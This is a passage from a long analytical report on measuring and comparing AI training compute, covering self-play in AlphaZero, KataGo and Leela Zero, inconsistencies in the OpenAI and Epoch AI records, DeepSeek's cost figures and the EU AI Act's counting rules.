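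The prototype also ran many more simulations per move against the professionals than a program does in training. It had 50 seconds per move, enough for about 80,000 simulations, while its opponents had no time limit. In tests with between 800 and 25,600 simulations, Tian and colleagues found that doubling the number typically made the program about 200 Elo points stronger. The 20–0 result is therefore weak evidence of how well the prototype would have played with only 1,600 simulations.

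### Leela Zero

Gian-Carlo Pascutto started the volunteer project Leela Zero to re-create AlphaGo Zero. Pascutto (2017), in *Zero performance*, a message to a computer-Go mailing list, first worked out how long this would take on a GTX 1080 Ti, a high-end graphics card for gamers. The card could evaluate 16,000 positions in 93 seconds with AlphaGo Zero's larger network, so a move with 1,600 simulations would take 9.3 seconds. AlphaGo Zero had played 29 million games, and Pascutto assumed 200 moves in each:

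29 million × 200 × 9.3 seconds ≈ 1,700 years.

Pascutto expected about 10 volunteers, or 80 with a lot of luck. The work would still take 170 years with 10 volunteers, or 20 years with 80. The message ended with a plea for someone to find a missing factor of 100.

Nobody found an error that large, but the replies suggested ways to avoid most of the computation. A network with half as many layers and half as many filters would be about eight times as fast. Pascutto thought that 400 simulations per move would be enough. Together, these changes would cut the computation by a factor of 32, to about 53 years on one card or eight months on 80. The project could also start with a small network and use its games to train a larger one later.

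Leela Zero's code came out five days after the message. The project's GitHub page, *leela zero*, called it "a fairly faithful reimplementation" of AlphaGo Zero but warned that users would still need a trained network. Volunteers had trained a strong one by April 2018, when Xinhua's *One man's Go program looks to remake AlphaGo Zero* (2018) reported that Leela Zero had beaten Chinese professionals online.

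This did not make Leela Zero as strong as AlphaGo Zero. Later that month, ELF OpenGo's prototype beat Leela Zero's then-current network by 980 games to 18, with 50 seconds per move for each side. Both programs had beaten professionals, but that score implies a gap of about 700 Elo points, so "superhuman" is too broad a standard for comparing training compute. Leela Zero eventually overtook ELF OpenGo, after a much longer training run and with a network twice as deep.

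### KataGo's fifty-fold saving

Wu trained KataGo on about 27 GPUs for 19 days, or 1.4 GPU-years. ELF OpenGo needed about 74 GPU-years on the same model of GPU to produce its final network, about 53 times as much. Wu also compared the two runs by the number of network evaluations, weighted by network size, and again found a factor of about 50.

The programs were well matched for such a comparison because they played the same game with final networks of the same size. At 1,600 simulations per move, KataGo won 239 of 400 games against ELF OpenGo, a lead of about 69 Elo points. When each program had 7.5 seconds per move on one GPU, KataGo won 254 of 400. KataGo was therefore slightly stronger in both tests, although it had used less compute in training.

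Wu estimated that KataGo needed about ten times less compute than Leela Zero. This estimate is rougher because some of Leela Zero's training data was missing and some came from ELF OpenGo's networks, and Wu did not count the compute used to train those networks. Bugs had also slowed the first 10 to 15 per cent of Leela Zero's run.

Wu could not test KataGo against AlphaZero, so the factor of 50 applies only to ELF OpenGo. Wu's figure for AlphaZero's Go run is 41 TPU-years, or about three days on 5,000 TPUs, which matches neither of DeepMind's papers. The 13 days reported in *Science* come to 178 TPU-years, or 1.56 million TPU-hours, and *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026) uses a similar figure of 1.5 million. KataGo used less than a hundredth as many chip-hours, but it ran on different chips and there was no match to compare their strength.

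Wu changed several parts of AlphaZero's method:

- **Search effort.** Instead of AlphaZero's 800 simulations for every move, KataGo at first ran 600 on a random quarter of its moves and 100 on the rest, an average of 225. It later raised these numbers to 1,000 and 200. A game gives the network only one result to learn from, however many moves it has, so quick moves provide more results for the same computing. KataGo learned move probabilities only from the full searches.
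- **Exploration.** KataGo gave every move that the search tried at the root a minimum number of simulations, √(2 × P × N), where P is the move's probability (including the random noise) and N is the number of simulations so far. After 600 simulations, a move with a probability of 1 per cent would have received at least three or four. If the move turned out to be bad, KataGo removed the extra simulations from the training record, so the network did not learn to recommend it.
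- **Global pooling.** A 3 × 3 filter looks at only a small part of the board. KataGo calculated averages and maximums over the whole board and fed them back into the network, so it could take distant stones into account.
- **Predicting the reply.** The network also learned to predict the opponent's next move.
- **Ownership and score.** The network learned to predict who would own each point at the end of a Go game and what the score would be. If a player lost because of a misjudgement in one corner, this showed the network where the mistake was, while a bare loss did not.
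- **Go-specific inputs.** KataGo received some information that AlphaZero had to work out for itself, such as whether a group of stones could escape capture. Two small rules also shortened the ends of games.

To measure what each change contributed, Wu repeated about the first two days of training without that change. The version with all the changes reached a rating of 1329 in that time.

| Change removed | Rating | Extra training time needed with the change removed |
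|---|---|---|
| Varying search effort | 1242 | 37% |
| Exploration | 1276 | 25% |
| Global pooling | 1153 | 60% |
| Predicting the reply | 1255 | 30% |
| Ownership and score | 1139 | 65% |
| Go-specific inputs and rules | 1168 | 55% |

Without any one of these changes, KataGo would have needed 25 to 65 per cent more training time to reach the same rating. The six effects multiply to a factor of about 9.1, which leaves a factor of 5.5 unexplained. Wu thought the short tests understated the benefits, because several of the benefits were still growing when the tests ended. He attributed some of the rest to differences in software.

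The size of the network probably also contributed, though Wu did not test its effect in this way. ELF OpenGo used its full-size network from the start, while KataGo began with a smaller one that needed about a twenty-fourth as much arithmetic per evaluation and reached full size only after 7.5 days.

The last two changes in the table are specific to Go, since chess has no territory. The other four together reduce compute by a factor of only about 3.6, so KataGo's results are no reason to expect a fifty-fold reduction in chess.

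KataGo's developers kept improving it after it reached ELF OpenGo's level. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), the original run took 513 GPU-days, while KataGo's later and stronger networks had taken more than 15,000. The later figure is over half of what ELF OpenGo used.

### OpenAI's estimate for AlphaZero

AlphaZero may itself have been cheaper to train than AlphaGo Zero. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, estimated for OpenAI that it needed an eighth of the computing to reach the same strength in Go. They began with an earlier OpenAI analysis, *AI and Compute*, which implied that AlphaZero's whole run had taken 4.4 times less computing than AlphaGo Zero's. AlphaZero had also caught up after 390,000 of its 700,000 training steps, so they calculated

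4.4 × (700,000 ÷ 390,000) ≈ 8.

The factor of 4.4 is doubtful, because AlphaGo Zero's self-play hardware is unknown. OpenAI also published *AI and Compute* in May 2018, before the longer Go run appeared in *Science*. If the 4.4 refers to the 34-hour run in the preprint, the same calculation would show no saving for the *Science* run, which used about nine times as many TPU-hours.

Even for the shorter run, the reduction in compute may have been small. AlphaZero's published match was against the version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days. If each of that version's training games used one TPU, its self-play took about 115,000 TPU-hours. AlphaZero would have reached 390,000 steps after about 95,000 TPU-hours, less than a fifth below that. If each game used four TPUs, AlphaZero needed about a fifth as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, which is still a smaller reduction than OpenAI estimated.

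Tian and colleagues compared the two methods by training a small network with each for 12 hours. The network trained by AlphaZero's method won all 100 games. AlphaZero's method doesn't wait for each new network to pass a test, which made self-play more than five times as fast on their hardware, so the winning network probably used more computing in its 12 hours. The experiment is good evidence that AlphaZero's method saves time, but not that it needs fewer operations.

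### Training and search in Hex

In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their two sides wins. The board can be any size, which makes the game useful for studying how the compute needed for training grows with difficulty. For *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Jones trained about 200 networks by AlphaZero's method on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. Jones saved 2,800 versions during training and rated them by playing them against each other.

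Between random and perfect play, each tenfold increase in training compute raised the best achievable rating by about 500 Elo points. A program with twice as much training compute as its opponent won about two-thirds of the games. Adding one row and one column to the board multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by about seven.

These results show roughly how much computing a small difference in strength can represent. If each tenfold increase in computing adds 500 points, a program that stopped 100 points short of its target would use 37 per cent less computing. Someone who ignored the gap in strength could attribute the saving to a better method.

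Jones also varied how many positions the programs searched during play, from 1 to 512. A program with a tenth of the training could play as well by searching about 15 times as many positions. Comparing programs that search different amounts can therefore hide a large difference in training.

The exact numbers may not carry over to chess. Hex has simple rules, Jones used small boards, and the best programs reached perfect play, which no chess program is known to have done. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites similar results for Connect Four and Pentago, two other fairly simple games.

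The experiments also used little compute, about 500 GPU-hours for all the training. On the 9 × 9 board, the fastest training run to produce almost perfect play took a little under three hours on one GPU.

### Cheap self-play in chess

Braun's program, the newest chess result, started from random play. Renting its eight GPUs for the whole run cost $43.20, compared with about $290,000 for AlphaZero's TPUs at early-2018 prices. Much of that difference comes from cheaper hardware, so the number of operations is a better comparison.

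| | AlphaZero | Braun's program |
|---|---|---|
| Training games | 44 million | 3.25 million |
| Simulations in training | 3.2 trillion | about 100 billion |
| Final network (blocks × filters) | 19 × 256 | 14 × 160 |
| Operations in self-play | 9.7 × 10²¹ | at most about 8 × 10¹⁹ |
| Simulations per move in the test | up to 4.8 million | 100,000 |
| Stockfish version in the test | 8 | 13 |
| Positions Stockfish searched per move | up to 4.2 billion | 200,000 |

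The operation count for Braun's program is too high because it is based on the final network, and the program started with a smaller one. Even by that count, self-play took less than a hundredth of AlphaZero's arithmetic. Part of the reduction came from using each position about four times in training. Short trials with up to eight uses produced similar strength.

Braun's program scored 53 per cent against Stockfish 13, which gave it a rating of 3,251. But Braun limited Stockfish to 200,000 positions per move, while in the preprint's match Stockfish had time to search about 20,000 times as many. Version 13 is a much better engine than version 8, but there is no reliable way to convert one test's result into the other's. The rating also depends heavily on search, because the same network was rated 1,658 without it.

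More training would probably not have closed the gap to the strongest engines. In a later 9.2-hour stretch, the average rating rose by only 3 points. Braun estimated that the program was still about 400 points below the top of the scale used for Stockfish 13, and thought it would need changes such as a larger network or more search in self-play to catch up. Both changes would require more computing.

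Braun also tested KataGo's approach of varying the search effort and found that it did not help in chess. Searches used 600 simulations on a quarter of the moves and 150 on the rest. The shorter searches took up 43 per cent of the simulations, but the network did not learn move probabilities from them. Chess games are much shorter than Go games, so results take less compute to produce and there is less to gain from shortening the searches. Braun kept global pooling, which seemed to speed up learning but made no clear difference to the final strength.

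Starting games from chosen positions is another way to reduce compute. *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* explains that AlphaZero uses a lot of compute on long games because every game begins from the opening position. Braun started about half of the training games from positions saved from earlier games, where the search had found a promising alternative that was not played. Braun did not measure how much compute this saved on its own.

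Some recent chess programs seem to need little compute because they leave out self-play. *Chessformer* (2026) trained its networks on games that Leela Chess Zero had already played in a 2024 run, using a network of 100 million parameters and 600 simulations per move. Anyone starting from the rules alone would also need the compute to generate such games.

Leela Chess Zero probably matched AlphaZero after starting from random play, but the training run that did so used about three times as much computing. No one has yet shown that a program can be trained to the same strength in chess with less computing than AlphaZero used.

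## How do historical records of AI compute count a self-play run?

The two best-known records of AI training compute seem to treat self-play differently. OpenAI's 2018 analysis evidently included the games that DeepMind's programs played against themselves, while Epoch AI's database now appears to count only network updates. For AlphaZero's chess run, including the games makes the total several hundred times larger. Whether AI training compute seems to have stopped growing after 2017 depends largely on whether AlphaGo Zero's total includes its games.

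### OpenAI's 2018 analysis

OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018) estimated the training compute of 15 prominent AI systems, starting with AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. From AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, the compute used in the largest training runs grew more than 300,000-fold, doubling every 3.4 months. At the two-year doubling time of Moore's law, it would have grown only sevenfold. OpenAI thought the main reason was that researchers kept finding ways to use more chips in parallel, and gave AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero as the most visible example.

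OpenAI counted the operations in a training run when it knew enough about the network. Otherwise it estimated them from the hardware and the training time, usually assuming 33 per cent utilisation for GPUs. It used both methods where it could, confirmed most of the figures with the systems' developers and aimed to be right within a factor of 2 to 3. For AlexNet, which trained on two GPUs for five to six days, the two methods agreed closely, with 0.0054 petaflop/s-days from counting and 0.0058 from the hardware.

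The published appendix works through the calculation for 11 of the 15 systems, but not for AlphaGo Zero or AlphaZero. The size of the totals nevertheless shows that OpenAI counted self-play. A run 300,000 times as large as AlexNet's comes to about 1,700 petaflop/s-days, or 1.5 × 10²³ operations. AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run produced 29 million games, with about 211 moves per game and 1,600 simulations per move. Its network had twice as many layers as AlphaZero's, so evaluating a Go position took about 32 billion operations. Self-play therefore took roughly

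29 million × 211 × 1,600 × 32 billion ≈ 3.1 × 10²³ operations.

That is about twice OpenAI's figure, but within that figure's margin of error. AlphaGo Zero also reused parts of its search trees, so the true number was probably lower. The learner's computation alone would have been far too little to account for OpenAI's total.

The AlphaZero figure on OpenAI's chart is probably not for the chess run alone. Hernandez and Brown's factor of 4.4 between the two programs puts it at about 390 petaflop/s-days, compared with 112 for the chess run. OpenAI could have plotted the preprint's 34-hour Go run, which comes to about 460, or all three games together, which come to about 350 if the TPUs ran at OpenAI's usual 33 per cent utilisation.

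### Epoch AI's entry for AlphaZero

Many comparisons of training compute now use Epoch AI's database, which covers more than 3,700 models. Epoch AI counts integer operations in full and prefers operation counts to estimates based on hardware. A model's total includes the training of any existing network it was built on, while fine-tuning (further training for a narrower purpose) has its own column.

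These rules don't mention self-play. The closest guidance is the field description reproduced in Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which says that figures not reported directly come from "GPU-hours or backpropagation gradient updates". The two methods would give similar answers for most systems but very different ones for AlphaZero, because 5,000 of its chips never updated the network.

Epoch AI lists AlphaZero with 1.1 × 10²⁰ operations and 5,064 chips. If all those chips had shared the work for nine hours, each would have averaged about 0.7 trillion operations a second, less than 1 per cent of a first-generation TPU's peak. The slowest network that Jouppi and colleagues measured on that TPU ran at about four times that average rate.

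The figure fits the learner much better. If each of the 64 second-generation TPUs had a peak speed of 180 trillion operations a second, their limit for the run was

64 × 180 trillion × 32,400 s ≈ 3.7 × 10²⁰ operations.

At 30 per cent utilisation, a common assumption, this becomes 1.1 × 10²⁰, which matches the figure in the database. Epoch AI therefore very probably left out the operations of the 5,000 TPUs that played the games, even though it included those TPUs in the number of chips.

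The entry is also too high for the learner. A four-chip board runs at 180 trillion operations a second, but the preprint's 64 TPUs were almost certainly single chips, which run at 45 trillion each. At full speed, they could have performed only 9.3 × 10¹⁹ operations in nine hours, which is less than the entry. At 30 per cent utilisation, they would have performed 2.8 × 10¹⁹, close to the 2.6 × 10¹⁹ obtained by counting the learner's operations. The entry is about four times the learner's computation and about a ninetieth of the whole run's.

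KataGo's entry seems to leave out self-play too. It lists 2.3 × 10¹⁹ operations, which over 19 days comes to 14 trillion a second. A single data-centre GPU could do that, but Wu used about 27.

Epoch AI used to count at least some of these programs differently. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) listed AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master, another of DeepMind's Go programs, as the first two models trained with more than 10²³ operations. The newer table gives AlphaGo Zero 6.5 × 10²⁰, at least 150 times lower, and AlphaGo Master 3.4 × 10²⁰, at least 290 times lower. Leaving out self-play would explain drops too large to come from a better estimate of the utilisation. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, moved in the opposite direction, from not being on the 2024 list to having 1.1 × 10²³ operations now.

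Epoch AI's *Changelog* doesn't mention these revisions, though it mostly covers changes to the documentation. Anyone using the database to compare game-playing programs with other systems should therefore note when they downloaded it.

### Should self-play count?

The main argument for counting only network updates is that records for other systems leave out the work of producing the data. AlexNet learned from 1.2 million photographs, and its compute total doesn't include the effort of taking or labelling them. If DeepMind had trained the same chess network on games between humans, nobody would have added the players' thinking to its training compute. On this view, the compute used by AlphaZero's learner is the fair equivalent of AlexNet's training compute, because both systems adjusted a network to fit examples with known answers. The learner used about 0.3 petaflop/s-days, the same as OpenAI's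 count for Deep Speech 2, a speech-recognition system from 2015.

Including self-play in training totals can also count the same computation more than once, because several networks can learn from the same games. *Chessformer*, for example, trained its networks on games that Leela Chess Zero had already played. Epoch AI's file on frontier models has a separate column for the compute used to generate synthetic training data, according to the field list in a copy of its database on DataHub, a site for sharing datasets. A similar column for self-play could show how much computing it took without adding it to the training total.

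The case for including self-play is stronger when the question is how much computing it took to create AlphaZero. The program had no existing games to learn from. DeepMind could not have obtained the same games elsewhere, because the network in training played them, and each batch depended on what it had learned from earlier ones. A team with only enough computing for the learner could not have repeated the run.

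AlexNet's total excludes human effort because it isn't computation, but AlphaZero's games were generated on chips that DeepMind reserved for the purpose. A total that leaves out those games therefore omits the main computation needed to learn without human examples.

Counting only network updates can also make very different runs look identical. AlphaZero's two published Go runs each had 700,000 training steps, so with the same network and batch size they would have the same total. Yet the later run played almost seven times as many games and used about nine times as many TPU-hours. KataGo reduced its computing by using short searches for most of its moves, which a count of updates would not show.

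The existing records aren't consistent about this either. In Google's Neural Architecture Search, a program designed networks and learned from how well each design performed after training. OpenAI counted the training of all 12,800 trial networks, which came to about 1.9 × 10²¹ operations. Epoch AI gives 2.2 × 10²¹, so it evidently counted them too. Apart from the network Google eventually chose, the trial networks had much the same role as AlphaZero's games, producing results for another network to learn from, so it is hard to see why a record should count one and not the other.

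The choice greatly affects comparisons with other systems. The table compares AlphaZero's chess run with AlexNet, at 4.7 × 10¹⁷ operations, and GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, at 3.1 × 10²³. Both figures are from Epoch AI.

| What the AlphaZero total includes | Operations | AlphaZero relative to AlexNet | GPT-3 relative to AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network updates only | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ | 55 times | 12,000 times |
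| Epoch AI's entry | 1.1 × 10²⁰ | 230 times | 2,800 times |
| Network updates and self-play | 9.7 × 10²¹ | 21,000 times | 32 times |

With self-play included, AlphaZero used about 3 per cent as much compute as GPT-3. Without it, the run looks tiny.

The last row counts an 8-bit integer operation in self-play as equal to a floating-point operation in AlexNet's training. OpenAI did the same and admitted that this made "FLOP" a slight misnomer. Counting only floating-point operations would remove nearly all of AlphaZero's self-play from the total, but for a reason unrelated to whether producing data should count. Someone who values 8-bit operations less could give them a lower weight, which would reduce the last row and leave the others almost unchanged.

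### How the AlphaGo programs affected the trends

AlphaGo Zero was the largest system in OpenAI's analysis, so the 300,000-fold increase depends on how its compute is counted. By Epoch AI's current figure, AlphaGo Zero used only about 1,400 times as much compute as AlexNet.

Training compute was already growing quickly before AlphaGo Zero. OpenAI estimated that Google's translation system of September 2016 took 79 petaflop/s-days, about 14,000 times as much as AlexNet. The estimate is rough, because OpenAI multiplied it by about 32 to allow for the larger dataset used in the final product. It implies that compute doubled every 3.5 months over four years, and none of that growth came from self-play. AlphaGo Zero then raised the record about 20-fold in just over a year, but it would not have set a record without self-play.

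In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), Sevilla, Heim and colleagues studied a larger set of 123 systems. They suggested that a separate group of very large projects had appeared in late 2015, beginning with AlphaGo. Compute for these projects doubled about every 10 months, while compute for other systems continued to double about every 6 months. When they limited their data to the period OpenAI had studied, they found a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's result. Removing the seven largest-scale systems lengthened it to 4.5 months.

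Sevilla and colleagues were not confident that the large projects were a distinct group. They had picked out the projects by eye and then chosen a statistical threshold that matched. They also pointed to a sharp increase in spending, citing Huang's estimate of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero and another estimate of $4.6 million for GPT-3. If AlphaGo Zero used one TPU per training game, as seems likely, its rental cost would have been nearer $8.8 million, which is still more than the GPT-3 estimate but much closer to it.

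Sevilla and colleagues excluded systems with unusually little compute from their trends but kept those with unusually large amounts, because they were interested in the largest runs. In an appendix, they tested how much AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero affected the trend among systems that set a new record for compute.

| Record-setting systems, 2016 to 2022 | With both AlphaGo programs | Without them |
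|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | 7 | 9 |
| Doubling time | 8.5 months | 7.5 months |
| Variation explained by the trend line | 66% | 93% |

Removing two systems increased the number of records because some later systems had fallen short of AlphaGo Zero's total. The doubling time changed little, but the remaining systems fitted the line much better. With the AlphaGo programs included, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the doubling time ran from 2.3 to 19.3 months, which is too wide to say much about the pace of growth. (The appendix's text gives the doubling time with both programs as one year, which contradicts its own table.)

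The 13 game-playing systems in the study showed no clear trend in compute. The confidence interval for their growth rate was so wide that it included a decline. Sevilla and colleagues suggested that there might be too few systems, or that different games might need very different amounts of computing. Inconsistent counting of self-play could add to the scatter.

### Did growth stall after 2017?

In *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, Lyzhov (2021) argued that OpenAI's trend had ended at about the time OpenAI published it. The compute used in the largest runs had doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times in the previous three years. Returning to the trend would have required a run roughly 100 times as large as GPT-3's, costing between $200 million and $1.5 billion. Sevilla and colleagues summarised the finding by saying that GPT-3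 had needed only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero.

This conclusion depends heavily on counting AlphaGo Zero's self-play. With Epoch AI's current figures, GPT-3 used about 480 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. That comparison exaggerates the growth, though, because AlphaGo Zero was no longer the largest system of its time by those figures. It is better to follow the record from one system to the next:

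| Date | Largest system so far, by Epoch AI's current figures | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | Google's translation system | 6.6 × 10²¹ |
| May 2018 | ResNeXt-101, an image-recognition network | 8.7 × 10²¹ |
| October 2019 | AlphaStar | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ |

(The table leaves out a few smaller records from autumn 2019.)

By this count, growth slowed earlier than Lyzhov thought. The record rose by only about a third between September 2016 and May 2018, then grew 36-fold in the next two years, a period in which Lyzhov saw almost no growth. Including self-play puts much of the increase in 2017 instead, which makes the following years look flat.

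The longer trend depends less on this choice. AlexNet and GPT-3 both learned from existing data, so the growth between them is the same however AlphaGo Zero is counted. Compute rose about 660,000-fold in under eight years, doubling every 4.8 months. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used for leading language models has since grown about fivefold a year, doubling roughly every 5 months. Lyzhov was therefore right that the 3.4-month doubling time would not last, but growth resumed after the stall. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's language model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, some 50,000 times as many as AlphaZero's chess run, including self-play.

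## What must a report of training compute say for runs to be compared?

A fair comparison of two training runs requires eight pieces of information about each, from the type of chip to the amount of search in the final test. DeepMind published about half of them for AlphaZero's chess run. The same questions now apply to language models, because they too learn partly from data they generate. Current laws set thresholds for training compute, but they don't all count the compute used to generate that data in the same way.

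### A reporting list

The difficulties with AlphaZero's figures suggest this list:

1. The type and number of chips for each job. "TPU" evidently meant a single chip in one of DeepMind's papers and a board of four in the other.
2. The hours that each group of chips ran.
3. The number format, because many chips run twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones.
4. The utilisation, preferably measured.
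5. The operations spent on generating data and on learning from it, as two separate totals.
6. Repeated and failed runs, with the compute they used.
7. The strength reached, and the test that measured it.
8. The search effort in that test, because a longer search can make up for less training.

The list leaves out money because anyone can calculate a cost from chip-hours and a price. Readers can work back from a cost to chip-hours only if the developer also gives the price.

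| | Published | Can be inferred | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 5,000 first-generation TPUs for self-play; 64 or 16 second-generation TPUs for learning | The learner had 64 chips on 16 boards | Number of CPUs in the servers |
| Hours | 9 in total, 4 to overtake Stockfish | 45,000 TPU-hours of self-play | Time that chips stood idle |
| Number format | Nothing | Mostly 8-bit integers in self-play | Format used by the learner |
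| Utilisation | Nothing | About 65% in self-play and 28% in learning | Measured values |
| Operations | No total, but 44 million games, 800 simulations per move and 700,000 steps | 9.7 × 10²¹ for self-play, 2.6 × 10¹⁹ for learning | How many simulations needed no new evaluation |
| Other runs | Independent runs performed similarly; another way of encoding moves trained slightly more slowly | Probably at least three full runs | Number of failed runs, and compute for all the others |
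| Strength | 155 wins, 839 draws and 6 losses against Stockfish 8 | A lead of about 52 Elo points | Strength against later engines |
| Search in the test | 4 TPUs, with 3 hours per game plus 15 seconds per move | Hundreds of thousands of simulations or more for a typical move | Average number of simulations per move |

Reporting the total number of network evaluations would have removed most of the uncertainty about the main run's compute. Neither paper gives enough information to estimate the compute for the other runs with any confidence.

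### Generation in language-model training

Early language models learned almost entirely from text that people had written, so producing the data added little to their training compute. It adds more in reinforcement learning, where a model makes many attempts at a problem, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the better attempts more likely. These attempts, called rollouts, have much the same role as AlphaZero's training games.

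Published measurements suggest that rollouts, in which the model generates answers, take about half of the training time or more. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) timed a model with 32 billion parameters on 16 Huawei chips. Generation, scoring and learning ran one after another, so their times can be added together. Generation took 49 per cent of each training step on average, and 58 per cent when the answers were longer. The lengths of the prompts and answers came from recorded traffic on Microsoft's Azure cloud, not from a real training set. According to *SortedRL* (2026), generation can take 70 per cent of the computing resources when answers run to 16,000 tokens, or word fragments.

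Generation can take an even higher share of the compute. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open language models, says that generation used about 5 times as much compute as learning in the 32-billion-parameter model, and 14 times as much in the 7-billion-parameter one. Generation would then account for 83 per cent of the two combined in the larger model and 93 per cent in the smaller.

These figures mostly describe chip time, and counting operations can give a very different result. As with AlphaZero's positions, learning from a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as generating it, so generation accounts for only a quarter of the operations if a model learns from each generated token once. Generation takes longer because the model produces its answer one token at a time, and *SortedRL* attributes the slow speed mainly to the time chips spend reading the model's weights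 and other data from memory.

Suppose that generation takes 70 per cent of the chip time but 25 per cent of the operations. The chips then perform about one-seventh as many operations per second when generating as when learning. Applying the utilisation measured during learning to the whole run would give two and a half times the true total. The list therefore includes utilisation as well as hours, ideally for each job.

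Self-play took most of AlphaZero's computing by either measure, because producing each position it learned from took 800 simulations. Some language-model training is now similar. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) trains a small model to suggest ideas that help a larger, fixed model solve problems. To score eight suggestions for one problem, the larger model writes 1,024 answers and a judge checks each one. A typical training step takes 413 seconds, including about 300 for writing answers, 85 for judging them and 10 for updating the small model. A report that counted only network updates would miss nearly all of this work, as it would for AlphaZero.

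### DeepSeek's cost figures

The best-known recent dispute about training costs concerns DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) put the cost of training the V3 language model at $5.576 million, assuming each Nvidia H800 GPU rented for $2 an hour. DeepSeek then used V3's base model to build R1, a reasoning model. It gave no training cost when it first released R1, but added a figure of $294,000, broken down in the updated *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), when *Nature* published the paper in September 2025.

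| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: main training on text | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: final training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero, an experimental version of R1 | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating data for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

The $294,000 covers only the last three stages, which make up a twentieth of the total. Using it as the price of R1 leaves out the earlier stages they build on.

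Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* said that the $294,000 came on top of about $6 million for the base model, V3. CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* set the smaller figure beside a 2023 remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that training foundational models had cost "much more" than $100 million. Altman was talking about the kind of training that produced V3, so his figure is better compared with V3's $5.6 million. The gap is still large, but it is about 18 times or more instead of 340.

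DeepSeek stated alongside the V3 figure that it covers only the official training run and excludes earlier research and trial runs on the model's design, algorithms and data. For R1, DeepSeek mentions preparatory experiments with a 30-billion-parameter model on older A100 GPUs, but the cost table has no line for them.

The computing used for V3 and R1 is also hard to separate. DeepSeek built R1 on V3's base model, and V3's final training used reasoning data from a model in the R1 series. The V3 report doesn't explain whether its 5,000 GPU-hours of final training include generating that data. The R1 paper doesn't divide its GPU-hours between making attempts and learning from them, although it lists the GPU-hours spent creating a separate dataset.

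SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, argued that DeepSeek had spent far more than the $6 million on the model. Its *DeepSeek Debates* put the company's spending on hardware at well over $500 million during its history. This is a fair warning against treating $6 million as the cost of developing V3, but the hardware could serve many projects over several years, so only part of its price belongs to V3, just as only a small part of the price of 5,000 chips belongs to AlphaZero's nine hours.

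DeepSeek's figure of 2.8 million GPU-hours looks sound, and it is much easier to check than its dollar figure. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimated from the model's size that training would take about 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations and 2.5 million GPU-hours. But it priced those hours at $2.9 million, about half of DeepSeek's figure, because it assumed a lower hourly rate.

V3 also shows why the number format matters. It uses about 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or about 340 trillion a second on each GPU. An H800 can do at most roughly 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or twice as many 8-bit ones. DeepSeek used a mixture of formats, so utilisation was about 35 per cent of the 16-bit peak or 17 per cent of the 8-bit peak. An outsider who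 estimated the total from a typical utilisation and the wrong peak could easily be out by a factor of two.

### Experiments and final runs

Few developers publish how much compute their experiments used. An exception is *DeepLoop* (2026), a small study of language-model design. Its published results took about 3,700 GPU-hours, and the experiments it left out took about 7,000. Counting only the published runs would miss 65 per cent of the project's compute.

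That share may not apply to larger projects. A company can reduce it by testing ideas on small models before one expensive run, as DeepSeek did for R1, but a large laboratory also tests many ideas that never reach a final model, which would raise it. SemiAnalysis says that one of DeepSeek's main innovations, a way of reducing the memory a model needs, took several months of staff time and GPU-hours to develop. V3 inherited it from an earlier model, V2, so V3's published cost includes none of that work.

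Figures for a final run can also leave out the computing used to find good settings. *Olmo 3* explains that reinforcement learning has less established theory behind it than earlier stages of training, so the developers had to run several experiments for each base model. AlphaZero mostly avoided such experiments by taking its settings from AlphaGo Zero, but no published total includes the computing used to tune AlphaGo Zero either.

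A report needs to list the compute used for experiments separately from the compute used for the final run, because combining them would make runs harder to compare. A team that publishes its first successful run and a team that tries 50 designs may train equally efficient models, but the second team's total would include all 50 designs. The final run's compute is what it takes to repeat the result once the method is known. Reporting the experiments as well shows more of what it took to find that method.

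### How current rules count

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission's guidelines on counting those operations (2025) give two definitions of training compute, which closely match the two ways of counting AlphaZero's compute.

For models without systemic risk, training compute means the compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. To decide whether a model poses systemic risk, developers must use a broader, cumulative total, which includes the compute used to generate any training data that isn't publicly accessible. This total also covers discarded data, so if a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it includes the compute used to generate all 100.

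The cumulative total can leave out:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible;
- evaluations and safety tests that don't improve the model;
- research that helps only through what people learn from it, and failed experiments in generating data;
- training a larger model whose outputs then teach a smaller one;
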